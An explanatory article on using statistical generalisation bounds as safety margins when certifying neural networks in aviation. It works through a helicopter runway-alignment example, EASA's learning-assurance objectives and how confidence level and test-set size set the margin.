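# Generalisation bounds as safety margins for learned models

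## Why does a measured error rate need a margin?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit, stated with a chosen level of confidence, on how much worse a learned model will perform on new data than on the data used to test it. It comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be established from a finite sample about a rule learned from examples. Safety engineers subtract the bound from the permitted failure rate of a system that contains a neural network, and the network must meet the lower rate in testing.

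*Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, works through such a requirement for a runway-alignment aid. During the final approach, a neural network uses the last twelve seconds of flight data to predict how much the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. Ordinary software converts the prediction into a correction towards the runway centreline and shows it to the pilot, who may ignore it. Misleading guidance counts as a "Major" failure on aviation's severity scale, and for that class the thesis allows failure on 5% of inputs before subtracting any margin.

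The aid has not been built, so it has no measured failure rate. The same thesis contains a table of invented results for a different network, which takes images. Its rows total about 58 failures in 7,284 inputs, or 0.8%. Suppose the runway network failed at the same rate on its test inputs.

The measured error rate of 0.8% doesn't by itself show that the model meets the 5% limit, because the 0.8% was counted on inputs already in a file and the limit applies to approaches that nobody has flown yet. Getting from one to the other requires some definitions, some assumptions and a margin added to the measured rate.

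### From an error to a failure rate

The runway network predicts a change of position, so almost every prediction has some error. The average error is a poor measure of safety, because a network with a mean error of 50 metres can still be a kilometre out on one input in a hundred. Dalla Corte therefore counts only errors above a fixed threshold as failures. For the runway aid, the threshold may not exceed about 0.2 nautical miles, or roughly 370 metres. This is the navigation accuracy required for the approach (0.3 nautical miles), divided by √2 to allow for simultaneous errors in latitude and longitude, and rounded down.

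With every output reduced to a yes or a no, the *measured failure rate* is a simple fraction:

p̂ = k / n

The measured error rate is p̂ = k/n, where k is the number of failures and n the number of test examples. It estimates the *failure probability* p, the chance of failure on a new input from the same distribution as the test data, which nobody can observe directly. The *generalisation gap*, p − p̂, is the amount by which the measured rate understates p. The *operational failure probability* p_op is the chance of failure per input in real use, where the inputs may follow another distribution.

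It matters which data developers use to measure p̂. They normally divide their data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the network's weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the network, for instance ones with different numbers of layers or learning rates. They keep the test set aside until the model is final and then use it to measure performance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks that the test set of a safety-related application share no data points with the other two sets.

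### The luck of a finite sample

One failure in 125 inputs and 58 failures in 7,284 both give an error rate of 0.8%. A network whose failure probability was exactly at the 5% limit would fail at most once in 125 inputs about 1.2% of the time. Over 7,284 inputs, the same network should fail about 364 times, and 58 is about sixteen standard deviations below that. A requirement based only on p̂ treats the two results the same, even though the larger test all but rules out a network at the limit and the smaller one leaves it a real possibility.

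A *generalisation bound*, or *sampling margin*, ε tells them apart, because it shrinks as n grows. It comes with a *significance level* δ:

P(p − p̂ ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true failure probability exceeds the measured rate by no more than ε. We call 1 − δ the *confidence level*. Dalla Corte sets δ at 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, so the 125-input test's one chance in eighty is far too high.

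The probability describes the procedure, not the particular network. If the developers repeatedly collected fresh test sets of size n, the inequality would be false for at most a share δ of them. The network's p is a fixed number, so for the one test set the developers have, the inequality either holds or does not. A confidence level of 99.99% therefore does not mean that this network has a 99.99% chance of being safe, or that it works on 99.99% of inputs.

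(Both EASA and Dalla Corte define the gap as an absolute difference, which also counts the cases where the model is better than its test result. For safety only the unfavourable direction matters, and a one-sided bound is enough.)

The calculation for 125 inputs treated them like 125 throws of the same biased coin. Statisticians call such examples *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.). Independent means knowing the outcome on one example does not help predict the outcome on another. Identically distributed means every example comes from the same source, with the same mix of easy and hard cases.

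Flight data can easily break the independence assumption. The runway network takes 60 readings at a time, recorded at five per second. If the developers start a new window at every reading, neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 readings, and a network that fails on one will very probably fail on the next. A thousand windows from a single approach then give far less information about the error rate than a thousand throws of the coin give about its bias. Dalla Corte's thesis lists correlation between consecutive errors among the system's uncertainties and prescribes an analysis of it, but its suggested bound still takes n as the number of independent observations.

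### Fitting and choosing on the same data

The coin-throwing picture also assumes that the developers fixed the network before looking at the inputs. Suppose they train 1,000 candidates, each with a failure probability of 5%, and keep whichever does best on the same 125 inputs. A single candidate gets through all 125 without a failure with probability 0.95¹²⁵, or about 0.16%, so on average 1.6 of the 1,000 candidates will do so. Even honest developers may well end up with a network that has p̂ = 0 but p = 5%.

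Training is a far more thorough version of the same search. The optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the training set, so a low training error is partly evidence of the network's accuracy and partly evidence that the optimiser succeeded in fitting those examples. In an extreme case, the network has memorised the examples, and its training error is no guide to its error on new ones.

A bound can allow for this, and the simplest way of doing so takes only two steps. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, starts with one candidate whose true error is above ε. The chance that it nevertheless gets all m training examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m. Now let the learning algorithm pick from a finite set of |H| candidates. The chance that at least one bad candidate gets everything right is at most |H| times as large. Requiring that

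|H| · (1 − ε)^m < δ

gives a bound that holds for all the candidates together, and therefore for the one the algorithm happens to choose. The price is visible in the factor |H|: the more candidates there were to choose from, the larger ε has to be for the same amount of data.

A held-out test set needs no extra margin for choosing among candidate models, because only one candidate is left when the set is first used, so |H| = 1. This advantage lasts only as long as nobody changes the model after seeing the result. EASA likewise notes that another development iteration after the test may invalidate the test set and require a new one.

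A generalisation bound always accounts for luck in sampling, but it accounts for fitting the model and choosing among candidates only if its derivation includes them. A formula derived for one fixed model can also be applied to training data, but the resulting number is not a valid bound.

### A change in conditions

So far, p has been the failure probability on inputs like those in the test set, but helicopters also fly in conditions that the test set may not represent. The usual way to keep use close to the test is to define an *operational design domain* (ODD), the stated set of conditions in which the model is meant to work. Dalla Corte gives the runway aid's ODD as a list of ranges, including radar altitude from 50 to 3,000 feet, ground speed from 120 to 160 knots, and heading within 20 degrees of the runway's. Conventional software checks the ranges in flight and switches the guidance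 off when an input falls outside them.

Staying inside the ranges is not enough to make p_op equal to p. The image network's invented table shows why. It divides the inputs by light and visibility, and the failure rate runs from 0.3% by day with more than 5 km of visibility to 4.8% at night with less than 1 km. The overall rate is a weighted average,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₆p₆

where each w is the share of inputs in one of the six groups. In the table only 96 of the 7,284 inputs, 1.3%, are from the worst group. Raise that share to 30%, as a winter of night flying in fog might, shrink the others in proportion, and the expected failure rate goes from 0.8% to about 2%. The network is the same, and so are its failure rates in each kind of weather. Every input still belongs to a group that the developers tested.

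EASA's definition of the ODD covers this, since it includes the *distribution* of the operating parameters as well as their range. Dalla Corte's table for the runway aid gives only ranges. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), defining an ODD remains a key challenge for developers who follow EASA's framework, and there are no regulatory guidelines on tools or methods for doing so.

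Conditions can also change in a way that no listed parameter records. In the runway aid, for example, the network did not get wind as an explicit input in training. Wind shows up only indirectly, through the difference between where the helicopter points and where it travels. An approach in an unfamiliar crosswind could pass every range check. EASA uses the term "novelty" for such inputs, which lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if it included the missing parameter.

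Generalisation bounds in the sense used here cover none of this, because they concern only the distribution that produced the dataset. A million test inputs from that distribution would make ε very small but leave p_op − p unchanged. Condurache lists distribution shift and the absence of very rare events from the sample as safety concerns in their own right. The theory sketched above assumes that neither occurs when it assumes a proper i.i.d. sample.

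### What "in-sample" refers to

In much of the literature, E_in denotes the *in-sample error*, E_out denotes the *out-of-sample error*, and the generalisation gap is the difference between them.

EASA uses "in-sample" in two senses in the same document. Its glossary defines in-sample data as the data used in development, mainly the training, validation and test sets together, but its objective on generalisation bounds defines E_in as the training error. Dalla Corte defines the gap using E_in computed on the "known datasets", such as the training, validation and test sets, although the resulting requirement must be met on the test set. The 0.8% borrowed above was measured on a selected model's validation data. If those data helped to select the model, the figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

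The same symbol can thus stand for an error rate measured on test, validation or training data, and the valid ε is different for each. On an untouched test set, ε depends only on n and δ. On validation data, it must also account for the number of versions the developers compared, and on training data, for every model the optimiser could have chosen. A reader of a safety argument should find out which dataset produced the measured rate before checking the formula for ε.

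The term "out-of-sample" is also ambiguous. EASA describes E_out as the expected operational error, which suggests p_op. But elsewhere the same document specifies that the "unseen data" in its definition of generalisation come from the same distribution as the training data, which makes E_out equal to p. The two quantities coincide only if operating conditions resemble the dataset. A reader who takes the term at face value will believe that the bound already accounts for changed conditions.

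### The general form of the requirement

The operational failure probability can be split into what the developers measured and two differences:

p_op = p̂ + (p − p̂) + (p_op − p)

The first bracket is the generalisation gap. With confidence 1 − δ it is at most ε, provided the bound suits the dataset. The second bracket is the effect of changed conditions. Let Δ, the *shift allowance*, be the most that the safety assessment is prepared to grant it, and let p_req, the *target*, be the highest failure probability the assessment allows. Then p_op stays within the target if

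p̂ ≤ p_req − ε − Δ

If a test-set bound's sampling margin depends only on n and δ, the developers can calculate it before they run the test and use it to set a pass mark. With the 5% target, an illustrative sampling margin of 1 percentage point and an illustrative shift allowance of 1.5 points, the pass mark is 2.5%. A network with a measured failure rate of 0.8% would pass.

Both margins are subtracted in the same way, but they are justified differently. ε comes from a theorem with a stated chance of being wrong, while Δ may come from flight experience, a stress test or an expert's judgement. The confidence level 1 − δ does not cover Δ. If Δ is too small, the inequality can hold at 99.99% confidence while p_op is above the target.

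Many published schemes include only ε. Dalla Corte requires p̂ ≤ p_req − ε and deals with changed conditions in other parts of the safety case, by assuming that the data are representative and that the domain does not drift over time, and by using software that switches the guidance off outside the ODD. This is equivalent to setting Δ to zero in the general inequality, so the 5% limit holds in operation only to the extent that those assumptions hold.

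## How is a generalisation bound written into a safety requirement?

To apply p̂ ≤ p_req − ε, someone must first choose p_req and δ and calculate ε. EASA developed its way of dividing this work through two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops neural-network avionics. EASA's 2024 concept paper describes the procedure but does not specify the values, which Dalla Corte tries to supply in a thesis.

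### From two research projects to guidance

The first project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a network for visual landing guidance as its example. The participants studied how a guarantee about performance on unseen data could be used in a safety assessment, alongside runtime monitoring and filtering (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*). The second, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that detects other aircraft.

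Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to individual pieces of hardware and software, then back up, testing each level against its requirements. The joint projects added a peak in the middle, which turns the V into a W. Developers train a network and test it on held-out data before converting it for the aircraft's computer. This test produces the performance guarantee that they pass to the safety assessment.

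Converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's hardware can invalidate the guarantee. Developers may round the network's weights or remove some of its connections, and the converted network can then give different outputs from the one they tested. Cima and colleagues treat preserving the guarantee through this step as a fundamental requirement. EASA accordingly asks for performance to be measured on both the trained and the converted model, and both measurements go back to the safety assessment.

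The project reports were research, and the second has a disclaimer saying that it should not be read as binding advice. The concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 2) is guidance. It consists of numbered *objectives* and, for most of them, *anticipated means of compliance*, which are ways EASA expects applicants to show that they have met an objective.

### The margin in EASA's guidance

EASA presents the margin as an extension of existing practice. Engineers often lack precise failure rates for ordinary components too, and under the guidance for large aeroplanes they should account for this uncertainty without compromising safety.

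EASA applies the same caution to learned models in three passages of its concept paper. Under SA-01-7, if a safety assessment is quantitative, the performance metrics should give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability. Under SA-01-8, the applicant should assess how the generalisation gap affects safety and specify margins on the performance requirements. The margins come from Objective LM-04, under which the applicant "should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds". EASA gives no value for ε or δ in any of the three passages.

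LM-04 allows applicants to obtain a bound in two ways. They can derive it from the training data and the model's complexity, but EASA considers that such bounds are often too large for neural networks unless there is an unreasonable amount of training data. Applicants can also use a test-set bound, which does not depend on the model's complexity but requires a large test set in addition to the training data.

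EASA illustrates the whole procedure with an example in nine steps. For the runway aid, they would look roughly like this:

1. Describe the inputs and outputs of the network and the conventional software around it. The runway network receives 60 readings of ten values each and returns two changes of position.
2. List the ways in which the network can fail. It may give no output, or a misleading one.
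3. Choose a metric and a provisional threshold, such as the share of predictions that miss by more than 0.2 nautical miles and a limit of 5%.
4. Work out how the metric translates into the probability of a failure. Here the share of large misses serves directly as the probability of misleading output per input.
5. Quantify the generalisation bound, and use it to specify a margin on the metric.
6. Translate the metric, now with its margin, into a failure probability.
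7. Analyse how later processing changes that probability. A filter on the network's output might remove some isolated errors.
8. Find the conditions in which errors are large and develop mitigations, for instance by excluding those conditions from the ODD.
9. Derive the safety requirements.

In step 5, engineers subtract ε from the limit to get the pass mark p_req − ε. In step 6, they add ε to the measured rate to get p̂ + ε, a cautious estimate of p for the rest of the safety analysis. The two uses are consistent because a network meets the pass mark exactly when its cautious estimate is within the limit.

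### Who supplies which number

The safety assessment starts from the consequences of a failure, so it is the natural place to set p_req. Dalla Corte also sets δ there. The people who collect the data and train the network estimate ε, and he says explicitly that this is not the safety team's responsibility. Any valid method is acceptable if it achieves the required δ.

A lower confidence level makes ε smaller, so developers who fall just short of the pass mark could accept one and pass with the same network and data. The safety team prevents this by fixing δ beforehand.

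If the bound makes the margins too large, EASA suggests either constraining the learning process further to obtain a stronger bound, or changing the system. Constraining the learning process works for training-data bounds, because a smaller or simpler family of models is less likely to contain one that fits the examples by luck. It doesn't improve a test-set bound that depends only on n and δ, so in that case the developers need more test data. Changing the system can help with either kind of bound. For example, an independent check on the network's output might make a higher p_req acceptable in the safety assessment.

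Repeating the test also lowers the overall confidence. Suppose the developers revise the network nine times after the first test and collect a fresh test set each time. Each of the ten bounds is false with probability at most δ, so the probability that at least one is false can be as high as 10δ. With δ = 0.0001, this is one in a thousand. To keep the total at one in ten thousand, the developers could use δ = 0.00001 for each test, which makes ε about 11% larger under Dalla Corte's suggested bound.

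Under Objective LM-14, the applicant should later verify the anticipated bound on the test set. This makes sense for a bound computed from training data. If the failure rate in training was 0.5% and ε is 2 percentage points, the failure probability should be at most 2.5%. A failure rate of 4% on a large test set would then indicate a problem, perhaps that the test data came from a different source. A rate below 2.5% is weaker evidence, because almost any test result would be consistent with a very loose bound. If the bound was computed from the test set, the applicant cannot use the same data to check it. EASA asks applicants to record evidence that the bound is valid but does not define how much evidence is enough.

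### EASA's reservations

EASA warns in the concept paper that the errors are "quantities on average", and that the bounds hold for almost all datasets and on average over all inputs. The parameter δ limits the probability of drawing a dataset for which the bound fails. Because the bound averages over inputs, a network can stay under the limit overall and still exceed it badly at night in fog. EASA addresses this in Step 8, and Dalla Corte adds separate limits for the worst groups of inputs.

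EASA also acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further investigation. One difficulty is that the two kinds of probability describe different things. A valve wears out at an unpredictable time, and its failure rate depends mostly on the valve itself. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so the randomness comes from which inputs arrive, and the failure probability depends on both the network and the mix of inputs.

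Aviation grades components by *development assurance level*, from A for those whose failure could be catastrophic down to D for those with minor consequences (and E for none). EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning part contains no items at level A or B, and it does not allow developers to lower the level of items within that part. For unsupervised learning, in which the training examples carry no correct answers, EASA accepts only level D, partly because generalisation bounds may be harder to establish. The runway aid uses labelled examples and its network is at level C, so it meets these limits.

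### A student's numbers

Dalla Corte calls the measured failure rate of a regression model, one that predicts a quantity, the *exceedance rate* (ExR). With p_fail for the failure probability, he writes the bound as

P(|p_fail − ExR| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.0001

The permitted ExR depends on how severe the consequences of misleading output would be: 10% for Minor, 5% for Major, 3% for Hazardous and 1% for Catastrophic, each minus ε. A master's thesis proposes these limits, and no regulator has set them. EASA does not currently accept the Hazardous and Catastrophic classes, and Dalla Corte says the limits for these two may need further investigation.

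For example, Hoeffding's inequality, the bound that Dalla Corte suggests, gives ε = 2.6 percentage points for the 7,284 inputs with a failure rate of 0.8%. This assumes that the inputs are independent and that the developers have not used them to choose the network.

| Severity of failure | Limit before margin | Pass mark | Network with p̂ = 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10% | 7.4% | passes |
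| Major | 5% | 2.4% | passes |
| Hazardous | 3% | 0.4% | fails |
| Catastrophic | 1% | below zero | fails, as would any network |

When ε is larger than the target, a network is rejected whatever its measured failure rate. In the Catastrophic row, even a network with no failures in 7,284 inputs would be rejected for this reason. The developers would need about 50,000 independent inputs to bring ε down to 1%, and even then a network would pass only if it had no failures.

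A rejection, such as the Hazardous result, can mean that the network is bad or that the developers have too little evidence that it is good, and the inequality does not distinguish the two. With four times as many inputs, ε would be half as large and the pass mark would rise to 1.7%, so a network that still failed on 0.8% of them would pass. δ also has to be fixed in advance, because relaxing it from 0.01% to 0.2% for the Hazardous row would let the network pass without any more tests.

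Dalla Corte uses a two-sided bound, although safety requires only a one-sided bound. In the example, a one-sided bound would reduce ε from 2.6 to 2.5 percentage points and change none of the four results.

### Where the numbers come from

Dalla Corte took the value δ = 0.0001 from Ranieri (2023) without arguing for it. Ranieri's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Safety process for aeronautical AI-based systems certification*, applied an earlier version of the process to a visual landing system for one of Leonardo's helicopters, and she later co-advised Dalla Corte. The text of her thesis is not public in the university's repository, so outsiders cannot check whether she gave a reason for the value.

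δ could be as high as 5% if the only concern were the combined chance that a network passes its test and then fails on a particular input. A network whose failure probability is above the 5% target can pass only if the bound is false, which happens with probability at most δ. The chance that such a network both passes and then fails on a particular input is therefore also at most δ. A network below the target fails on a particular input at most 5% of the time.

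But after a wrong approval, every helicopter with the same network has the same excessive failure rate on every approach until somebody notices. This is a good reason to make δ much smaller than p_req, but it doesn't determine whether δ should be one in ten thousand or, say, one in a thousand. That choice depends on how many bad approvals an authority would tolerate.

The severity limits rest on judgement too. Dalla Corte describes them as "quite ambitious" given the state of the art, but reachable and demonstrable with a well-executed learning process. This suggests that developers can meet the limits, but it doesn't show that a helicopter that meets them is safe enough.

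In the same thesis, the permitted probability for random hardware faults in the runway aid falls from 10⁻³ for Minor failures to 10⁻⁵ for Major ones, a factor of a hundred, while the network's limit falls only from 10% to 5%. The hardware targets are per flight hour and the network's limits are per input, so the absolute numbers are not comparable, but the steps between classes are. If a Major failure is bad enough to justify hardware a hundred times more reliable, it is hard to see why a network only twice as reliable should be enough.

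Dalla Corte answers that the percentages are not stand-alone safety objectives, because monitoring, fallback functions and the pilot are supposed to catch many of the network's failures before they do harm. That is a reasonable design, but it makes the 5% depend on how many failures these other layers catch, which the thesis does not estimate for the runway aid.

### Starting from the hazard instead

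Engineers can also calculate a limit backwards from the harm it is supposed to prevent. Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose this for safety-critical systems in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, with cars and railways as their main examples. They start from a *tolerable hazard rate*, the highest rate at which the system may produce a particular dangerous situation.

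The developers train a classifier, estimate its error probability in controlled experiments and calculate a generalisation bound. If the bound is not good enough, they add data and repeat these steps. Once the bound is good enough, the safety engineers combine it with the measured error, add the chance that the computer running the classifier breaks down, and calculate how much the resulting failure probability contributes to the hazard.

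To see what this can demand, suppose that the tolerable rate is one hazard per million hours, that the system relies on the classifier ten times an hour, and that one classifier failure in a hundred leads to the hazard. Then

10 × p × 0.01 ≤ 0.000001

and p may be at most 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 inputs. The numbers are invented, but they show how far a derived limit can be from a figure like 5%. The calculation also makes every assumption visible. Anyone who thinks the classifier's failures are less dangerous has to defend a smaller value than one in a hundred.

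Each of these factors needs its own evidence, however, and ε has to be smaller than a limit that may already be tiny. Kaindl and Kramer present the method in a vision paper and have not applied it to a system. They also admit that the loop uses statistics only heuristically. Bounds that use the training error assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution, and adding difficult cases to the training data in each round can violate that assumption.

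However, they see a possible advantage for learned classifiers over conventional software, because a valid bound would put a number on a classifier's failure probability. In practice, nobody has a method for doing this for a newly written program. The automotive standard ISO 26262, for instance, relies on sufficiently rigorous development to reduce the remaining risk. EASA asks for both kinds of evidence, since a network must meet the demands of its assurance level as well as its performance requirement.

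### From guidance to regulation

LM-04 already matters to companies that want approval, although it is not law. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA handles early applications through special conditions based on the concept paper's objectives. They say applicants typically meet LM-04 by combining extensive testing on varied data with theoretical analysis, which is a looser reading of the objective than a single ε at a stated δ.

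EASA looked to MLEAP, an EU-funded research project, for concrete means of compliance with the main learning-assurance objectives. Dalla Corte, citing the project's final report of May 2024, concludes that almost all available techniques for estimating the generalisation gap apply too narrowly, scale badly or give bounds that are too conservative.

In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes its requirements as independent of any particular technology. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the regulations of each aviation domain. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 lists aims such as maintaining the current level of safety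 but does not mention generalisation bounds, so it leaves open whether a quantified bound will become an obligation, remain one accepted way of meeting a broader obligation, or disappear.

The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are writing a joint industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first release in mid-2026, while the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. The planned release covers only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues' outline of the draft includes data management, model design, validation and verification, but no numerical bound. They stress that the text may still change.

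The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a different objection to the draft, which is that it concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model that ends up in the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for several properties of the trained model, including its expected error in use and a quantitative level of confidence in its output, and to show how the deployed system meets them. The FAA's list does not name generalisation bounds, but a test-set bound on the converted network could supply part of that evidence, because it limits the failure rate of the model that will fly, with a stated confidence.

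## How do confidence level, significance level and dataset size set the margin?

The margin of 2.6 percentage points in the runway example comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For a fixed model and n fresh, independent test inputs, it reads

P(|p − p̂| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The left side is the chance that the measured failure rate differs from the failure probability p by ε or more. The leading 2 on the right side accounts for the measured rate being either too high or too low. Because n is in the exponent, the chance of a large error falls very quickly as n grows. ε is squared because the random error in an average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The right side doesn't include the task, the type of model or p, so developers can use the formula before they know how well the network works.

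Setting the right side equal to δ and solving for n gives the size of the test set:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If n is already fixed, the same equation gives the margin, ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

| Margin ε | Inputs at δ = 0.05 | Inputs at δ = 0.01 | Inputs at δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4,600 | 6,600 | 12,400 |
| 1% | 18,400 | 26,500 | 49,500 |
| 0.5% | 73,800 | 106,000 | 198,000 |

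Halving the margin takes four times the data. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001, a factor of 500, takes only 2.7 times the data because δ is inside a logarithm. Cutting it further to one in a million would take another 46%. Reducing δ therefore takes far less extra data than reducing the margin by the same factor. For the same reason, a team that is short of data gains little by relaxing δ. With 7,284 inputs, a δ of 0.05 would still leave a margin of 1.6 points.

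Dalla Corte remarks that the choice of δ is indirectly a requirement on the size of the dataset. That is true only once the target and the expected failure rate are also known. A network passes if ε is no larger than p_req − p̂, so the developers need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2(p_req − p̂)²)

For a network that fails on 0.8% of its test inputs, with δ = 0.0001, this comes to about 2,800 test inputs for a 5% limit, 10,200 for a 3% limit and 1.2 million for a 1% limit. The last figure is so large because the measured rate is only 0.2 percentage points below the limit.

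### Why rare failures need less data

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate p, including 50%, where test results vary the most. The variance of the measured failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. At p = 50% this is 0.25/n, and at p = 0.8% it is about 0.008/n, or roughly a thirtieth as much. Because Hoeffding's formula allows for the variance at p = 50%, it gives a wider margin than necessary for a network that rarely fails.

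The scatter of a rarely failing network is easy to calculate directly. If the inputs are independent and each one either fails or does not, the number of failures K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−j), summed over j from 0 to k

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n inputs fail. The *exact binomial bound* is the largest p for which this probability is at least δ. For any larger p, a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability below δ. Statisticians also call it the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, urges researchers to report test results this way. He describes the bound as "essentially, perfectly tight" because, for a classifier with a large enough true error, it is false in exactly a fraction δ of cases. The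 bound has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it immediately.

Engineers who prefer a formula can use the *relative-entropy Chernoff bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, either p is no larger than p̂ or

KL(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n

where KL(p̂‖p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) measures how different a coin with failure rate p̂ is from one with failure rate p. The upper limit is the largest p that satisfies the inequality.

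Langford's proof is short. For any positive number λ, the event K ≤ k is the same as the event e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk). Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can be far above its average, and applying it here gives

P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk) · (p·e^(−λ) + 1 − p)^n

Minimising the right side over λ gives e^(−n·KL(p̂‖p)), and setting this equal to δ gives the bound. Replacing KL(p̂‖p) with 2(p − p̂)², which is never larger, then gives Hoeffding's formula, with ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) because the result covers only one direction. This replacement barely loosens the bound when both rates are near 50%, but loosens it a lot when they are near zero.

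A looser version of the Chernoff bound shows where the saving comes from:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ · ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n

The square root now contains p̂, so a low failure rate makes the margin smaller. With no failures, the square root is zero and only the last term remains, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Langford's example is a rule for predicting rain that was wrong on 38 of 100 days. At δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error between 26% and 50%, and the exact calculation narrows this to between 30% and 47%. The improvement is modest because 38% is fairly close to 50%.

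Another common shortcut is to take the measured rate plus or minus two standard deviations, as if the results followed a bell curve. Langford tried this on decision trees trained on a collection of public datasets. Some of the intervals went below 0% or above 100%. When a tree made no errors on its test set, the interval had no width, as if a finite test had proved the tree perfect. This second defect is much worse for safety, and it occurs close to zero failures, where a good network is likely to be.

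### The runway example again

The exact bound changes the verdict on the network with about 58 failures in 7,284 inputs, if its results count as those of an untouched test set. At δ = 0.0001, the bounds put the failure probability at no more than

- 3.4% with the two-sided Hoeffding bound
- 1.33% with the Chernoff bound
- 1.26% with the exact binomial bound.

All three are below the 5% limit for Major failures, but Hoeffding's figure is above the 3% limit for Hazardous ones and the other two are well below it. The network's rejection in the Hazardous class was therefore an effect of the formula. The data were good enough. (A bell-curve calculation at the same δ would give 1.18%, which is too low.)

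There is one practical complication. The exact margin depends on how many failures occur, so nobody can calculate it before the test and subtract it from the limit. The developers can still fix a pass mark in advance, though. For a given limit, they look for the largest number of failures that a network exactly at the limit would stay within with probability at most δ. For 7,284 inputs and δ = 0.0001, the pass marks are:

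| Limit before margin | Pass mark with Hoeffding | Pass mark with the exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| 3% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 1% | none | 0.6% |

At this test size, no network can pass in the Catastrophic class under Hoeffding's inequality, but one with a measured rate of up to 0.6% would pass under the exact bound. The example network, at 0.8%, fails under both. To pass at that rate, it would need about 41,000 inputs by the Chernoff formula, compared with 1.2 million by Hoeffding's.

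Dalla Corte's process accepts any valid method that achieves the required δ, so applicants can use the exact bound, which is never larger than the one-sided Hoeffding bound. The only reasons to prefer Hoeffding are that its formula fits on one line and that it also works for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as graded scores, to which the binomial distribution does not apply.

### Tests without a failure

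If no input fails, the exact bound becomes very simple. A network with failure probability p gets through n independent inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out every p above the target, the developers need (1 − p_req)^n ≤ δ, or approximately

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p_req

For a 1% target and δ = 0.0001, the approximate rule requires 922 inputs and the exact condition requires 917. Hoeffding's inequality requires 49,500, 54 times as many. Halving the target doubles the number of inputs under the approximate rule but quadruples it under Hoeffding's inequality.

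A single failure raises the requirement from 917 inputs to about 1,170. The developers can plan for this, for instance by deciding beforehand to test 1,170 inputs and accept one failure. They cannot, however, test 917 inputs and then add 253 more at the same δ after seeing a failure, because that counts as a repeated test and can double the chance of a wrong approval.

Very small targets require many inputs, even with no failures. A target of 0.00001, the value in the hazard calculation for a classifier used ten times an hour, requires about 921,000 failure-free inputs at δ = 0.0001. With Hoeffding's inequality, it would require about 50 billion.

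### What δ measures

δ is only the frequency of false bounds among test sets, so it doesn't limit how wrong a false bound can be. A network that meets a 5% limit only because of a lucky test set might fail on 6% of inputs or on 60%, and δ would be the same.

δ also isn't the chance that a network which has passed its test is bad. Suppose every network that companies submit has a failure probability of 6%, against a limit of 5%. At most one in 10,000 of them passes, exactly as the bound promises, but every network that does pass is above the limit. To say how likely an approved network is to be bad, an assessor also needs to know how many of the networks submitted were bad in the first place, and a test-set bound contains no information about that.

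The term *significance level* comes from hypothesis testing, where a researcher rejects a hypothesis if the data would be very unlikely under it. The significance level is the highest permitted chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the network is above the limit, and approving the network amounts to rejecting it. A high confidence level is therefore equivalent to a low significance level, and the 99.99% confidence level in the example corresponds to a significance level of 0.01%.

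Writers often confuse the confidence level, 1 − δ, with the significance level, δ. Langford speaks of "a confidence δ", although his bounds hold with probability 1 − δ. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) also uses "confidence" for the probability that a bound is false. Dalla Corte calls δ the significance level, as is usual, but calls 1 − δ the "confidence tolerance". An engineer who reads that the "confidence" must be 0.9999 and enters that number as δ in Hoeffding's formula gets a margin of 0.7 percentage points for 7,284 inputs instead of 2.6. The formula then guarantees only that the bound holds with probability 0.0001. Engineers can catch this mistake by checking that a stricter requirement makes the margin ε larger.

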